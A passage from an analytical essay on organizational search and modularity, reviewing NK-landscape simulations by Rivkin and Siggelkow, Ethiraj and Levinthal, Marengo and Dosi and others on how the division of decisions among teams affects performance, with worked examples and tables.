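Firms that don't know the pattern can still search more widely. Rivkin and Siggelkow measured how much this helps by comparing a firm that changes one decision at a time with a firm that can change one or two. Both started from the same random configuration and searched for 300 periods. At *K* = 2, wider search raised the final payoff by 0.023 on centralized landscapes and by 0.068 on dependent ones, on a scale where the global peak has a payoff of 1. Across all the patterns and values of *K*, the improvement correlated with the number of peaks (0.827). The experiment left out the cost of trials, which a real firm would have to weigh against the gain.

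The block-diagonal pattern gained 0.057, while the diagonal pattern, which has more peaks, gained 0.039. The size of the blocks probably explains the difference. In a block of three decisions, a firm that can change one or two at once can reach six of the seven alternatives. It misses a better configuration in that block only if it would have to change all three decisions together.

The pattern also affects whether managers should act independently. In another experiment, Rivkin and Siggelkow compared their decentralized firm with their hierarchical one, in which a chief executive decides on the managers' proposals. Each firm had two managers with six decisions each. At *K* = 2, the hierarchical firm did slightly better on random landscapes, by 0.0070, but the decentralized firm did better on dependent ones by 0.0321, or about 3% of the best possible payoff.

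The paper attributes the reversal to the independent managers' freedom to accept temporary losses, which is more useful when there are more poor peaks to escape. Across patterns and values of *K*, the decentralized firm's advantage had a correlation of 0.915 with the number of peaks.

A more specific reason may also apply in the dependent matrix. No other decisions affect Manager A's six, so A can quickly choose the better option for each and then stop. Manager B, who controls the sensitive decisions, can then look for options that fit A's choices, which no longer change. A chief executive would have blocked many of A's improvements, because each one also changes the contributions of B's decisions, often for the worse.

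On block-diagonal landscapes, the two firms performed almost equally at every value of *K*. This is unsurprising at *K* = 2, where the boundary between the managers falls between blocks and cuts no dependencies. At *K* = 3, the boundary runs through the middle block, but the difference was still zero to four decimal places. Cutting a dependency can cause harm, as the laptop teams found, but the extra exploration can apparently offset that harm on average.

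### When a dependency changes a contribution only partly

All of these results rely on the NK model's assumption that a decision's contribution is completely redrawn whenever any influence on it changes. Rivkin and Siggelkow suspect that this is why counting only two extreme kinds of decision predicts the number of peaks so well. They write that if a change in one decision only partly altered another's contribution, one might also have to measure how concentrated the influence is. They leave this speculation for others to investigate.

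Rahmandad later proposed a model without redrawing. It gives each decision an effect of its own and adds a separate effect for each combination of decisions. With two decisions, s₁ and s₂, each set to 0 or 1, the payoff is

c₀ + c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + c₁₂s₁s₂

where the computer draws each *c* at random. Changing s₂ from 0 to 1 shifts the value of s₁ by c₁₂ but leaves c₁ in place. With more decisions, the model adds terms for larger combinations, up to a maximum size *M*.

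This model has far fewer peaks than the NK model. With 14 decisions and every possible combination, it averages 27, compared with 1,092. Rahmandad also finds that complementarity, where choosing one option makes others more worthwhile, reduces the number further. If all the choices complement one another, there are rarely more than two peaks.

Rahmandad concludes that switching to this model changes the number of peaks more than switching between NK patterns does. The evidence is mixed. For 12 decisions and *K* = *M* = 6, the new model has 14.9 peaks, and the NK patterns range from 32.6 to 248.7. For *K* = *M* = 2, however, the new model has 6.0 peaks, which is not far from the random NK pattern's 11.7 but far below the dependent pattern's 133.3. *K* and *M* also measure different things, since *K* is the number of influences on each decision and *M* is the size of the largest combination.

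A model from evolutionary genetics gives clearer evidence that pattern still matters without complete redrawing. Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima*, describe the strength of interactions by γ, the correlation between the effect of a change before and after some other element changes. If γ is 1, there are no interactions. If γ is 0, as when an NK model has every possible dependency, the effect before the other change says nothing about the effect after it. For *N* elements with two options each and no special pattern, the expected number of peaks is

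2^N ∫ φ(x) Φ(x√((1 − γ)/(1 + γ)))^N dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. With *N* = 12, this gives 315 peaks at γ = 0, about 76 at γ = 0.5 and about 14 at γ = 0.8.

Ghafari and colleagues then hold the average strength of the interactions fixed and vary their pattern. Grouping the interactions into blocks increases the number of peaks. They call the increase slight because they judge it on a logarithmic scale, against the range from one peak to nearly all configurations. The increase can be large in absolute terms, and in long genomes the ratio between the numbers of peaks in the two patterns grows exponentially with the number of genes. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) likewise finds two classes of pattern in which the number of peaks grows at different rates as the genome gets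 longer.

Confining the interactions to a small subset of genes has a much stronger effect. Each of the remaining genes then has one best option and creates no peaks of its own, so the total number of peaks falls sharply. As in the centralized pattern, only a few elements pose a difficult choice, but in the centralized pattern the influential decisions still affect all the others.

The contrast between the centralized and dependent patterns is harder to carry over to Rahmandad's model, because it depends on the direction of the dependencies. In the model, two decisions share a single interaction effect, c₁₂, so the case and the fan always affect each other equally. Rahmandad notes that smooth functions rule out one-way interactions, and leaves testing different patterns to future work.

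## What happens when work is divided too finely or too coarsely

A firm rarely knows all the interactions among its decisions before it forms its teams, so it has to guess where to draw the boundaries. It may separate decisions that depend on each other, or give one team decisions that have little to do with one another. Ethiraj and Levinthal compared these two errors in their 2004 simulation and concluded that a firm unsure of the structure should err towards fewer, larger modules.

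### Thirty decisions in five groups

The simulated firm faces 30 decisions with two options each. The decisions form five groups of six, with dense dependencies within each group and sparse ones from each group to the next, so the problem is nearly decomposable. The designers don't know this grouping. They take the decisions in order and divide them into 1, 3, 5, 6, 10, 15 or 30 equal modules. A design with more than five modules is *over-modular*, and one with fewer is *under-modular*.

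In each period, every team tries one random change and keeps it only if its own module's average rises. The teams do this at the same time, each assuming that the others will change nothing. Ethiraj and Levinthal ran the simulation 100 times, each time with a new landscape and random starting configuration. A random configuration has a payoff of about 0.5.

| Modules | Decisions in each | Trials per period | Dependencies within groups that the design cuts | Payoff at period 100 |
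|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 | 0% | 0.663 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 21% | not statistically different from five modules |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 0% | 0.680 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 47% | not statistically different from five modules |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 60% | significantly lower |
| 15 | 2 | 15 | 80% | significantly lower |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 100% | cycles between 0.565 and 0.575 |

The shares of cut dependencies come from a separate count, not from Ethiraj and Levinthal's article. The count assumes that every decision depends on the other five in its group, which gives 150 dependencies in all. The article's matrix and one of its examples imply this pattern, although its text lists only three influences on one decision. With six modules, for example, a boundary after decision 10 splits the second group, decisions 7 to 12, into four and two, which cuts 16 of the group's 30 dependencies.

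The single module eventually does well, reaching 0.6847 by period 1,000, but five modules achieve nearly as much by period 100. Ethiraj and Levinthal give two reasons for the delay. A single team makes only one trial per period, and in a large module a change has to suit more decisions at once. The first reason must account for nearly all of the gap between one module and five. Apart from the few links between groups, a switch affects the same six contributions in both designs, so the firm accepts or rejects it on the same grounds. But in 100 periods the five teams make 500 trials, while the single team makes 100.

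Whether it is safer to divide work too coarsely than too finely therefore depends on how much time the firm has. At period 25, the single-module and 30-module designs trailed the five-module design about as clearly as each other, with *t* values of 17.3 and 16.0 respectively. By then, the single-module design had gone through fewer trials than it had decisions.

### How one team's gain restarts another team's search

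The designs with five modules or fewer improve steadily, while the finer ones rise and fall. With 30 modules, the firm makes little progress after period 10 because the teams keep disturbing one another.

Suppose two teams are designing neighbouring modules of a chip, and each must decide whether its module sends a signal early or late. Module A combines the two signals, so it works best when they arrive together. Module B suffers interference when they overlap, so it works best when they arrive apart. With invented contributions, the possibilities are:

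| A's signal | B's signal | A's contribution | B's contribution | Payoff | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | early | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 | B switches to late |
| early | late | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 | A switches to late |
| late | late | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | B switches to early |
| late | early | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | A switches to early |

Starting from the first row, team B raises its own score from 0.2 to 0.8, but this lowers A's from 0.7 to 0.3. Team A then switches and raises its score to 0.9, which lowers B's to 0.4. Two more changes return the teams to the first row. Every change improves the score of the team that makes it, yet the payoff averages only 0.55 over the cycle. A designer judging by the whole chip would stop at the payoff of 0.65.

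Unlike the laptop teams discussed earlier, which settled on a poor configuration, these teams never settle. If the eight contributions are random, this happens in one case out of eight. It becomes more likely as more teams share a group of linked decisions. In the 30-module design, six teams control each group, and the chance that no configuration satisfies all six is about 35%. With five such groups, the chance that at least one can never settle is about 88%, ignoring the links between groups.

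Kauffman and Johnsen (1991) studied a similar process in biology, where the fitness of each species depends on the genes of the species it interacts with. Kauffman later called the result "dancing landscapes", because when one species evolves, the fitness peaks of the others shift.

The disturbance also does more damage as the firm improves. When a team changes a decision, the contributions that depend on it in other modules take new random values, which average 0.5. The firm loses nothing on average if those contributions previously averaged 0.5, but if they averaged 0.68, each falls by an average of 0.18. A firm can therefore make early progress with very small modules and then stall. Ethiraj and Levinthal add that a single firm's payoff rises and falls repeatedly, though averaging over 100 runs largely hides this.

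### Why six modules still do well

The six-module design cuts almost half of the dependencies within groups, but its payoff is not statistically different from the correct design's. The payoffs may still differ, since 100 runs may be too few to detect a small difference, but there are reasons to expect any difference to be small.

With six modules, each team still takes account of much of the harm it does, because an average of 2.7 of the five dependencies that affect each decision remain inside its module, compared with 2 for ten modules and 1 for fifteen. Some disturbance is also useful, because a team that has reached a local peak has no reason to move until a neighbour's change lowers its score. Ethiraj and Levinthal argue that moderate disturbance keeps the firm from settling too early on a poor design, much as Rivkin and Siggelkow's independent managers benefited from accepting temporary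 losses. In *Divide to Coordinate* (1994), Kauffman, Macready and Dickinson likewise found that dividing a problem among selfish subsystems can improve the performance of the whole. In their model, the best partitions often lie close to the transition from order to chaos.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it varies only the number of modules and assigns decisions to them by dividing the list into equal pieces. The three-module design counts as under-modular, but it also splits two of the true groups. Modules of 12, 12 and 6 decisions would have cut no dependencies within groups. A firm that wanted six modules could have kept four groups whole and halved the fifth, which would have cut 12% of the dependencies instead of 47%.

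A firm can also have the right number of modules and still divide the work badly. If it assigned the 30 decisions one at a time to five teams in rotation, each team would have six decisions, but 93% of the dependencies within the true groups would be split between teams. Ethiraj and Levinthal tried modules of unequal size but left them out of the main analysis because they would mix the effects of wrong assignment with those of having the wrong number of modules. Equal modules have the same problem whenever their boundaries don't line up with those of the true groups.

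### Swapping whole modules between firms

Modules also allow *recombination*, in which a firm replaces one of its modules with another firm's. Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated ten firms with different starting configurations on the same landscape. In one version, a firm compares a module with another firm's counterpart and keeps whichever scores higher. In another, it copies a random module from another firm, and firms with higher overall payoffs are more likely to be copied.

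When the firms had the correct five modules, choosing by module score worked much better than copying from successful firms. With 100 firms instead of ten, choosing by module score alone worked less well, because each comparison involved only two firms. Overall payoff then became useful for screening out weaker firms.

By a rough calculation, the best of ten random firms has an expected payoff of about 0.58, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over 30 decisions. They cancel out less over six, so the best of ten versions of a six-decision module has an expected payoff of about 0.68. A firm that recombined the best versions of all five modules would therefore reach about 0.68 without improving any decision itself.

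The advice to err towards integration reverses when firms copy each other but do no local search. Five modules is still the best design, but designs with too many modules lose less than the corresponding designs with too few. A firm with a single module can only copy another firm completely, so it can never do better than the best starting configuration. More generally, copying a large module brings in unsuitable decisions along with good ones. Ethiraj and Levinthal do not think this case matters much in practice, because firms that copy modules without ever adapting them are hard to find.

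When local search is added, making modules too large is again safer than making them too small. The five-module design reaches a payoff of 0.718, and the three-module design is not significantly different. The 15- and 30-module designs end only slightly above their starting payoffs, and the others finish between 0.69 and 0.71. Very small modules undermine recombination because a copied module is useful only if its surroundings resemble those in the firm it came from, and that resemblance soon disappears when every team keeps changing its decisions.

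Ethiraj and Levinthal then fitted separate straight lines to the results on either side of five modules to estimate how much each error reduced the payoff. Each module too few lowered it by 0.0059, and each module too many lowered it by 0.0075. They calculate that this difference is significant (*t* = 2.34) if the two regressions are independent. That independence is doubtful because both regressions use the results for five modules.

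The straight line also fits the over-modular side poorly. At a loss of 0.0075 per module, the ten-module design should end at about 0.68 and the fifteen-module design at about 0.64. The ten-module design did better than that, and the fifteen-module design did far worse. The firm loses little until its modules shrink from three decisions to two, and then it loses most of its gains. On the under-modular side, even a single module, five times too large, ends less than 0.03 below the best design. This contrast supports the asymmetry better than the two slopes do.

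### The Itanium project

Ethiraj and Levinthal illustrate their argument with Intel's oversized Itanium chip. The engineers tried for months to shrink its modules, but the modules kept growing as rough designs became detailed ones. Senior managers then adopted a new manufacturing process that shrank every wire and transistor but caused a few months' delay. When the engineers then worked on the slow signals, a change to one module could disrupt the work of several hundred people.

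The signal problem closely resembles mutual disturbance in the model, but the size problem is different because all the modules had to fit on the same piece of silicon. However Intel grouped the work, the space left for each module depended on the size of all the others. Giving each team a fixed area might have helped more than dividing the work differently.

The case shows that separating dependent work can be expensive. It doesn't show that Intel had too many modules, because nobody built the same chip with fewer teams, and a single team of 500 people could hardly have weighed every change together.

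Intel also had little opportunity for recombination because it and Hewlett-Packard backed only one design, in a project estimated to cost $5 billion. Ethiraj and Levinthal contrast this with personal computers, where processors and disk drives have their own markets and buyers can compare them. The parts of the Windows operating system have no such markets, so each part's quality is harder to judge.

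### Whether to err towards integration

A different model supports the opposite advice. *Optimal modularity* (Frenken and Mendritzki, 2011) starts with *N* elements that all affect one another. It then adds *M* interface standards, which have no function of their own but affect all the other elements, so that the original elements can be divided into *M* equal modules that depend on one another only through the standards. Once the designers have fixed the standards, teams can search their modules in parallel.

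If every element has *A* options, there are A^M ways to set the standards, and for each one the teams need A^(N/M) periods to try everything in their modules. Finding the best design therefore takes

A^M × A^(N/M) = A^(M + N/M)

periods. The exponent is smallest when *M* is the square root of *N*. With nine two-option elements, an undivided search takes 2⁹ = 512 periods. Three modules with three standards need only 64, but nine modules with nine standards need 1,024.

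For 30 two-option elements, the formula gives 2,048 periods for either five or six modules, and 8,192 for either three or ten. With 30 modules it gives about two billion periods, twice as many as with no division. In this version, dividing too finely is generally no safer or riskier than dividing too coarsely, since half the best number of modules takes exactly as long as double.

Frenken and Mendritzki's preference for over-modularity comes from a second version, with modules inside modules. With *L* levels, the exponent becomes L × N^(1/L), which is smallest when *L* equals the natural logarithm of *N*. For 100 elements, the exponent is 100 with one level, 20 with two, about 12.6 with five and 15.8 with ten, so having too few levels is much worse than having too many. However, with ten levels the smallest modules would contain only 1.6 elements each. If a module must contain at least two,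 100 elements allow no more than six levels, which is barely above the optimum.

Over-modularity also means different things in the two models. In Ethiraj and Levinthal's, extra modules separate parts that depend on each other, and nobody manages the consequences. In Frenken and Mendritzki's, standards cover every dependency between modules, and teams don't change those standards while they search. Frenken and Mendritzki point out that their model favors modularity because it counts only search time, not the time needed to create the standards. They conclude that the comparison doesn't settle how modular a system should be. They also doubt that teams often work without any coordination, which seems a fair criticism of applying the asymmetry directly to real firms.

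Fang and Kim (2018), in *The power and limits of modularity*, replicated Ethiraj and Levinthal's model and compared it with another search procedure called S-search. Much of S-search's advantage came from changing several decisions at once. S-search also did better on problems that were not modular, though by a smaller margin. For managers who don't know whether their partition fits the task, Fang and Kim recommend changing several decisions in one module at a time and letting someone responsible for the whole organization evaluate the result.

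This advice leaves the modules as they are and changes how the firm judges its experiments. In the chip example, it would stop the cycle at 0.65. Working on one module at a time matters too, because two changes that would each help on their own can do harm together. But this isn't enough by itself. When Ethiraj and Levinthal let only one randomly chosen module change in each period, their results were similar, because the teams still judged changes by their own scores.

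Fang and Kim's approach of working on one module at a time gives up the parallel trials that make small modules fast. Evaluating the whole also helps only with changes that somebody proposes, and Marengo and Dosi argue in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving* that decentralized organizations facing complex problems are very unlikely ever to generate the best solution.

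A firm may also start with a few decisions and widen its search later. *Dealing with complexity* (2015) finds in another simulation that adding decisions in steps can give a better final result than considering them all from the start, especially if the firm begins with the decisions that influence many others and leaves the highly dependent ones until later. Under time pressure, the stepwise approach can lose its advantage over integrated search. In Ethiraj and Levinthal's model, by contrast, a shortage of time hurts the integrated firm most, so a firm short of time can't rely on either result without knowing which kind of search it is doing.

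The teams in Ethiraj and Levinthal's model know exactly how a change would affect their own scores, but real teams do not. *Two faces of decomposability in organizational search* (Chang, 2023) examines this problem using singles and albums released between 1995 and 2015. A record company that produces and evaluates singles can try more alternatives than one that works on whole albums. But Chang argues that it may also suffer more from imperfect evaluation, so the extra trials that small modules allow are worth less when the firm cannot reliably tell which ones succeeded.

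## Solutions that a partition cannot reach, and why the right partition is hard to find

Even a firm that judges every change by the payoff of the whole can't adopt a change that nobody proposes. Suppose a firm makes two decisions, each with options 0 and 1:

| First decision | Second decision | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The firm starts at 00 and gives each decision to a separate unit. The first unit can propose 10, which would lower the payoff to 0.6, and the second can propose 01, which would lower it to 0.5. The firm rejects both and stays at 00, where the payoff is 0.8. A single unit holding both decisions can also propose 11, which would raise the payoff to 1.0.

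Marengo and Dosi argue from cases like this that the division of labour determines which solutions anyone ever generates, and that selection, whether by a manager or a market, can only choose among those. If separate suppliers sold the two components, a supplier offering option 1 would find no buyers, because its part would make the current product worse. They argue against economists such as Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, who expected competition to produce efficient firms even if nobody designed them.

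### What counts as a decomposition

In their model, a problem is a set of configurations with a ranking from best to worst. A *block* is a set of decisions that one unit may change together, and a *decomposition scheme* is a collection of blocks that covers every decision. Blocks may overlap, so a scheme is more general than a partition. The *size* of a scheme is the number of decisions in its largest block. In the example above, the separate units form a scheme of size 1 and the single unit a scheme of size 2.

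A unit can change any or all of the decisions in its block, and the firm keeps the change if the whole configuration ranks at least as high as before. A scheme decomposes the problem perfectly if the firm can reach the best configuration from every starting point. If the ranking has no ties, this means the search can't stop anywhere else. A single block containing every decision always passes this test, but it may need 2^N trials, so Marengo and Dosi look for the smallest scheme that passes.

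They prove that some problems have no smaller scheme. If the second-best configuration differs from the best in every decision, only a unit that controls all the decisions can move from the second-best to the best. This is true of the two-decision firm, where 11 is the best configuration and 00 is the second best.

Their example has three decisions and ranks the configurations, from best to worst, as 100, 010, 110, 011, 001, 000, 111 and 101. Three one-decision units can stop at either 100 or 010, and from three of the eight starting points they always end at 010. If one unit instead holds the first two decisions and another holds the third, the search can stop only at 100, so this scheme of size 2 is a perfect decomposition. From 001, for example, the first unit moves the firm to 011, the second moves it to 010, and the first then moves it to 100.

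The partition works even though each unit's best choice depends on the other's. The first unit's best choice for its two decisions is 10 if the third decision is 0, but 01 if it is 1. The third decision should be 1 if the first two are 00, and 0 otherwise. Marengo and Dosi describe perfect decomposition as dividing a problem into isolated parts, but their definition allows units to depend on each other as long as their adjustments can't leave the firm stuck below the best configuration.

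A *near-decomposition* relaxes the goal by letting the firm accept any of the μ best configurations. A scheme passes if the firm can reach at least one of them from every starting point. In the three-decision example, one-decision units fail if the firm insists on the best configuration, but pass if it accepts either of the best two. Marengo and Dosi also prove that accepting more configurations never requires larger blocks. The definition concerns the quality of the result, unlike Simon's near-decomposability, which concerns the strength of the links.

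### Speed and final quality

Problems with randomly placed dependencies can rarely be decomposed perfectly. Marengo and Dosi found that NK problems with 12 decisions usually needed a block of all or nearly all 12, even when *K* was small. They then generated 100 random rankings that no smaller scheme could decompose perfectly. When they raised the share of acceptable configurations by a few per cent, the necessary block size fell considerably, and each decision removed from the largest block halved the expected search time.

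The formula for the expected number of peaks when every decision affects every other extends to larger blocks, and it shows how steep the trade-off is. If the units can propose *m* alternatives to each of the 4,096 configurations, a random ranking has 4,096/(*m* + 1) expected stopping points:

| Blocks | Alternatives the units can propose | Expected stopping points | Average rank of a stopping point (0 is worst, 1 is best) |
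|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve of one decision | 12 | 315 | 0.93 |
| Six of two | 18 | 216 | 0.95 |
| Four of three | 28 | 141 | 0.97 |
| Three of four | 45 | 89 | 0.98 |
| Two of six | 126 | 32 | 0.99 |
| One of eleven and one of one | 2,048 | 2 | 0.9995 |
| One of twelve | 4,095 | 1 | 1 |

Moving a single decision out of the undivided block creates, on average, a second configuration where the search can get stuck. But a firm that accepts a configuration in the top 1% or so can usually find one with two blocks of six decisions, which leaves 126 alternatives to consider instead of 4,095. Whether that is good enough depends on how much better the best configuration is than the fortieth best.

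Marengo and Dosi also compared twelve one-decision units with a single undivided search on a problem that could not be perfectly decomposed into smaller parts. The small units led for the first 180 iterations, but they had already settled on a local optimum. The undivided search overtook them and reached the best configuration between iterations 3,000 and 3,800. Marengo and Dosi conclude that strong competition favours organizations that divide their work more finely than the problem warrants.

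These are typical runs, not averages. In a completely random ranking, changing one decision is no likelier to help than changing all twelve, so small units can take an early lead only if several of them try changes in the same iteration. Otherwise, the problem must have some regularity that small changes can exploit, as most real products presumably do. *Toward Formal Representations of Search Processes and Routines in Organizational Problem Solving*, a later survey by Dosi, Faillo and colleagues, makes the more cautious claim that there may be trade-offs between accuracy and speed.

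The model also allows a firm to change schemes during a search. Once the search is close to a good configuration, smaller blocks are usually enough to reach it. Marengo and Dosi think this fits industries in which integrated firms develop a new technology and specialized firms refine it later. However, smaller blocks make it less likely that anyone will find a different and better design.

### Competition between schemes

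*The Structure of Problem-Solving Knowledge and the Structure of Organisations* (Marengo, Dosi and colleagues, 2000), the earlier and broader version of this work, tests ways of dividing problems whose smallest perfect decomposition is known. Its simulation has 180 agents of six types, which divide 12 decisions into equal blocks of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12.

On a problem made of three blocks of four, agents with blocks smaller than four soon got stuck. Agents with blocks of four all found the best configuration quickly, and undivided agents improved slowly but steadily. Agents with blocks of six were slower than those with smaller blocks, and some still got stuck, because the boundary between their two blocks split a true block in half.

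Marengo and colleagues then added selection. After every ten trials, they replaced the 30 worst agents with copies of survivors, which kept the survivor's scheme but started from a random configuration. On problems made of blocks of two, three, four or six, agents with the matching scheme came to dominate. On problems that could not be decomposed, agents with smaller blocks displaced those that treated the problem as a whole. Only the latter could always find the best solution, but they were too slow to survive until they found it.

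The result also depends on what else the firm gains from dividing its work. If specialized units keep improving at whatever solution they have settled on, finer divisions of work become more common even for problems that are hard to divide well.

Frequent change has the opposite effect. In both papers, when the ranking kept changing but its structure stayed the same, undivided search took over, even on problems where every decision was independent. Marengo and Dosi explain this with a problem that ranks configurations by their value as 12-digit binary numbers. From the lowest configuration, changing one digit at random gains 341 places on average, while jumping to a random configuration gains about 2,048. Near the top, small changes are better. From the second-best configuration, changing a random digit has a 1 in 12 chance of reaching the best, compared with 1 in 4,095 for a random jump.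 A firm whose environment changes frequently spends much of its time near the bottom, where random jumps gain more.

Marengo and Dosi also report that many different schemes coexist in a population of 100 competing organizations. Some of that diversity arises because five new organizations with random schemes enter every ten iterations.

### Redefining the decisions

Instead of redrawing the boundaries between units, a firm can change what the units decide. Marengo and colleagues prove that every problem has an encoding under which one-decision units always find the best solution. Their method ranks the configurations and relabels them with binary numbers in order of rank. For the two-decision firm, this gives:

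| Original configuration | Payoff | New label |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0.5 | 00 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 01 |
| 00 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 11 |

Changing any digit of the new label from 0 to 1 raises the payoff, so two separate units reach the best configuration from any starting configuration. The first digit records whether the two original choices match, and the second records the original first choice, so one unit could be responsible for compatibility and the other could choose the option that both parts use.

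However, the method requires the full ranking, so whoever constructs the encoding already knows the answer. The proof shows that a convenient way of framing the problem always exists, but it doesn't help anyone find one. In most problems with many decisions, the new digits also won't have such a simple meaning.

### Is finding the partition harder than solving the problem?

Both papers claim that finding the smallest perfect decomposition is harder than finding the best solution. Marengo and Dosi write that this is easy to prove, but neither paper gives a proof. The claim is supported by their algorithm, which first ranks all 2^N configurations. It then starts with one-decision blocks, checks whether the best configuration is reachable from all the others, and merges blocks until it is. The ranking already identifies the best configuration, so finding the decomposition this way takes more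 work than finding the solution, though a faster method may be possible.

A weaker claim holds for a firm that knows nothing about the problem in advance and learns only by trying configurations. In the worst case, it needs about as many trials to be sure of the right partition as to be sure of the best configuration. Suppose the two-decision firm has tried 00, 01 and 10. If 11 yields 1.0, it is the best configuration and the two decisions belong together. If 11 yields only 0.55, the best configuration is 00, and separate units will find it from any starting point. The firm can't be sure of either the best configuration or the right partition until it has tried 11. With *N* decisions, it may need nearly all 2^N trials to be sure of either.

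The comparison changes if the firm can measure payoffs exactly and the problem has a simple structure. Exact payoffs reveal which decisions depend on each other. In the example, switching the first decision lowers the payoff by 0.2 when the second is 0, but raises it by 0.5 when the second is 1. Suppose there are 30 decisions in five independent groups of six. Starting from any configuration, the firm can test every pair in 466 trials: the starting configuration, 30 single changes and 435 double changes. In the NK model, these trials are almost certain to reveal the groups. Finding the best solution then takes at most another 320 trials, or 64 for each group. The firm can therefore find the right partition before it finds the solution, without trying all of the roughly one billion configurations.

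Real payoffs are noisier than this, and a firm that can only rank its options has no payoff differences to compare. Still, the partition is not always harder to find than the solution. That depends on what the firm can observe and how the decisions interact.

*Bounded Rationality and the Search for Organizational Architecture* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) cites a different result by Schaefer (1999), that finding the correct modules for a randomly specified structure is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly as the problem grows. But Schaefer's result concerns the hardest cases, and it doesn't show whether finding the modules is harder than solving the design problem itself.

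### Reorganizing by trial and error

Managers can also start with a poor partition and improve it. Ethiraj and Levinthal simulate 100 organizations, each with a random number of departments and a random assignment of decisions to them. The managers don't see the true structure. They compare two departments at a time and roughly diagnose which decisions belong where. They can then split a department, combine two, or move a decision from one to another.

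The decisions form true groups with every possible dependency inside them. In some versions there are only a few links between neighbouring groups, and in others there are many. The links also run either one way or both ways. Ethiraj and Levinthal call the one-way structures hierarchical, but they mean an order of precedence and not a chain of command. They illustrate the four structures with the relationship between research and manufacturing in different industries, and count how many different designs survive:

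| Links between groups | Illustration | Designs left in a stable environment | Designs left if the environment changes with 5% probability each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few, one-way | Pharmaceuticals | 1 | 25 to 35 |
| Few, both ways | Cars | about 6 | 25 to 35 |
| Many, one-way | Biotechnology | 1 | 25 to 35 |
| Many, both ways | Semiconductors | no lasting reduction | no lasting reduction |

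When only one design remained, it was the true structure. Managers found it even when every decision in one group affected every decision in the next, so strong links between departments don't by themselves prevent a firm from finding its groups. When links run both ways, a decision can appear to belong in whichever department it isn't in, so managers keep moving it back and forth. Ethiraj and Levinthal suggest that this may be why real companies reorganize repeatedly.

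A firm doesn't need to find the exact structure to benefit from reorganizing. When there were few links between groups, firms that improved their decisions but kept their random departments reached a payoff of 0.614 by period 100, while those that also reorganized levelled off at about 0.684. With many one-way links, reorganizing firms reached 0.676, which is not statistically different from 0.684. Even with many links in both directions, where managers never found the true groups, reorganizing still gave better results than keeping random departments.

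In Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation, when there were few links, firms performed about equally well whether the links ran one way or both ways, although more designs survived when they ran both ways. Their claim that one-way links are a necessary and sufficient condition for successful redesign fits only one measure of success, and it is too strong for a simulation of four structures.

Reorganization lost its value when the environment changed quickly. With 60 decisions and a 25% chance of change in each period, firms that reorganized were no more likely to survive than firms that never did. They performed about as well on average, but with twice the variance. Each change in this model reshuffles the groups and redraws all the payoffs, and Ethiraj and Levinthal admit that changes this sweeping are probably rare in practice.

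### Starting with part of the problem

A firm that can't identify the groups can instead vary how much of the problem it considers at once. Team New Zealand did this when it designed a yacht for the America's Cup. It first concentrated on the hull, tried only simple variations of the keel, and ignored the mast and sails until the hull was good.

In *Dealing with complexity*, Oliver Baumann and Nicolaj Siggelkow simulate this approach with eight decisions that all affect one another. One team starts with a single decision and judges changes only by that decision's contribution to the payoff. When it can find no more improvements, it adds a second decision and judges changes by both contributions, and so on until it considers all eight. An "integrated" team considers all eight from the start and judges every change by the whole payoff, but changes only one decision at a time. Despite its name,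 it searches exactly as Marengo and Dosi's one-decision units do.

The integrated team found the best configuration in 5.35% of runs and averaged 0.860 of the best possible payoff. The team that widened its search step by step found the best configuration in 6.96% of runs and averaged 0.876. Both teams end at local peaks, but the second is less likely to stop at a poor one.

The two-decision firm shows how this can happen. Suppose the decisions contribute 0.7 and 0.9 at 00, but 0.9 and 0.3 at 10. A team that considers only the first decision switches it, because that decision's contribution rises from 0.7 to 0.9, even though the firm's payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.6. When the team also takes on the second decision, it can move from 10 to 11 and reach 1.0. But if it tries reversing the first decision before it tries the second, it returns to 00 and stays there.

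Baumann and Siggelkow's team benefits from accepting a temporary loss, as Rivkin and Siggelkow's independent managers do. Marengo and Dosi's rule forbids such a loss. But the team must eventually consider the whole payoff. When it always judged each decision by its own contribution, it did far worse than the integrated team. Its advantage also disappeared when it added decisions gradually but judged them by the whole payoff from the start.

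The steps don't all have to be small. A team that began with five decisions and added the other three one at a time averaged 0.875, nearly as much as the fully gradual team. A team that added three decisions one at a time and then the remaining five together averaged only 0.864. With fewer than about 18 periods available, the integrated team did best, because the others had too little time to correct their early, narrow choices.

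The gradual team also had to evaluate more designs, an average of 50.7 compared with 13.4 for the integrated team. If the main expense is evaluating designs, it would be better to have an integrated team start from three random configurations and keep the best result. That team would evaluate only about 40 designs and have roughly a 15% chance of finding the best configuration, twice that of the gradual team. The gradual team's disadvantage is smaller if the main expense is measuring how well each part performs. It needs only about 17% more measurements than a single integrated search, because it looks at just a few parts in its early stages.

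## Mapping dependencies to order and group tasks

Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulated managers had to improve their departments by trial and error, but engineers can often ask the people who do the work what information they need. The engineers record the answers in a design structure matrix and use it to put tasks in order, divide them among teams and look for dependencies worth removing.

Don Steward first published the method in 1981, according to the reference page *Design and Structure Matrix (DSM)*. *The design structure system* (Steward, 1981) addresses a gap in critical-path planning, which assumes that a task can start once the tasks before it are finished. In design work the dependencies often run in circles, so no order satisfies this assumption, and planners have to decide where to use an estimate to get started and how to repeat the work afterwards. By the time of Browning's (2001)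 review, *Applying the Design Structure Matrix to System Decomposition and Integration Problems*, the method had spread to project planning, systems engineering and organization design.

### Collecting the entries

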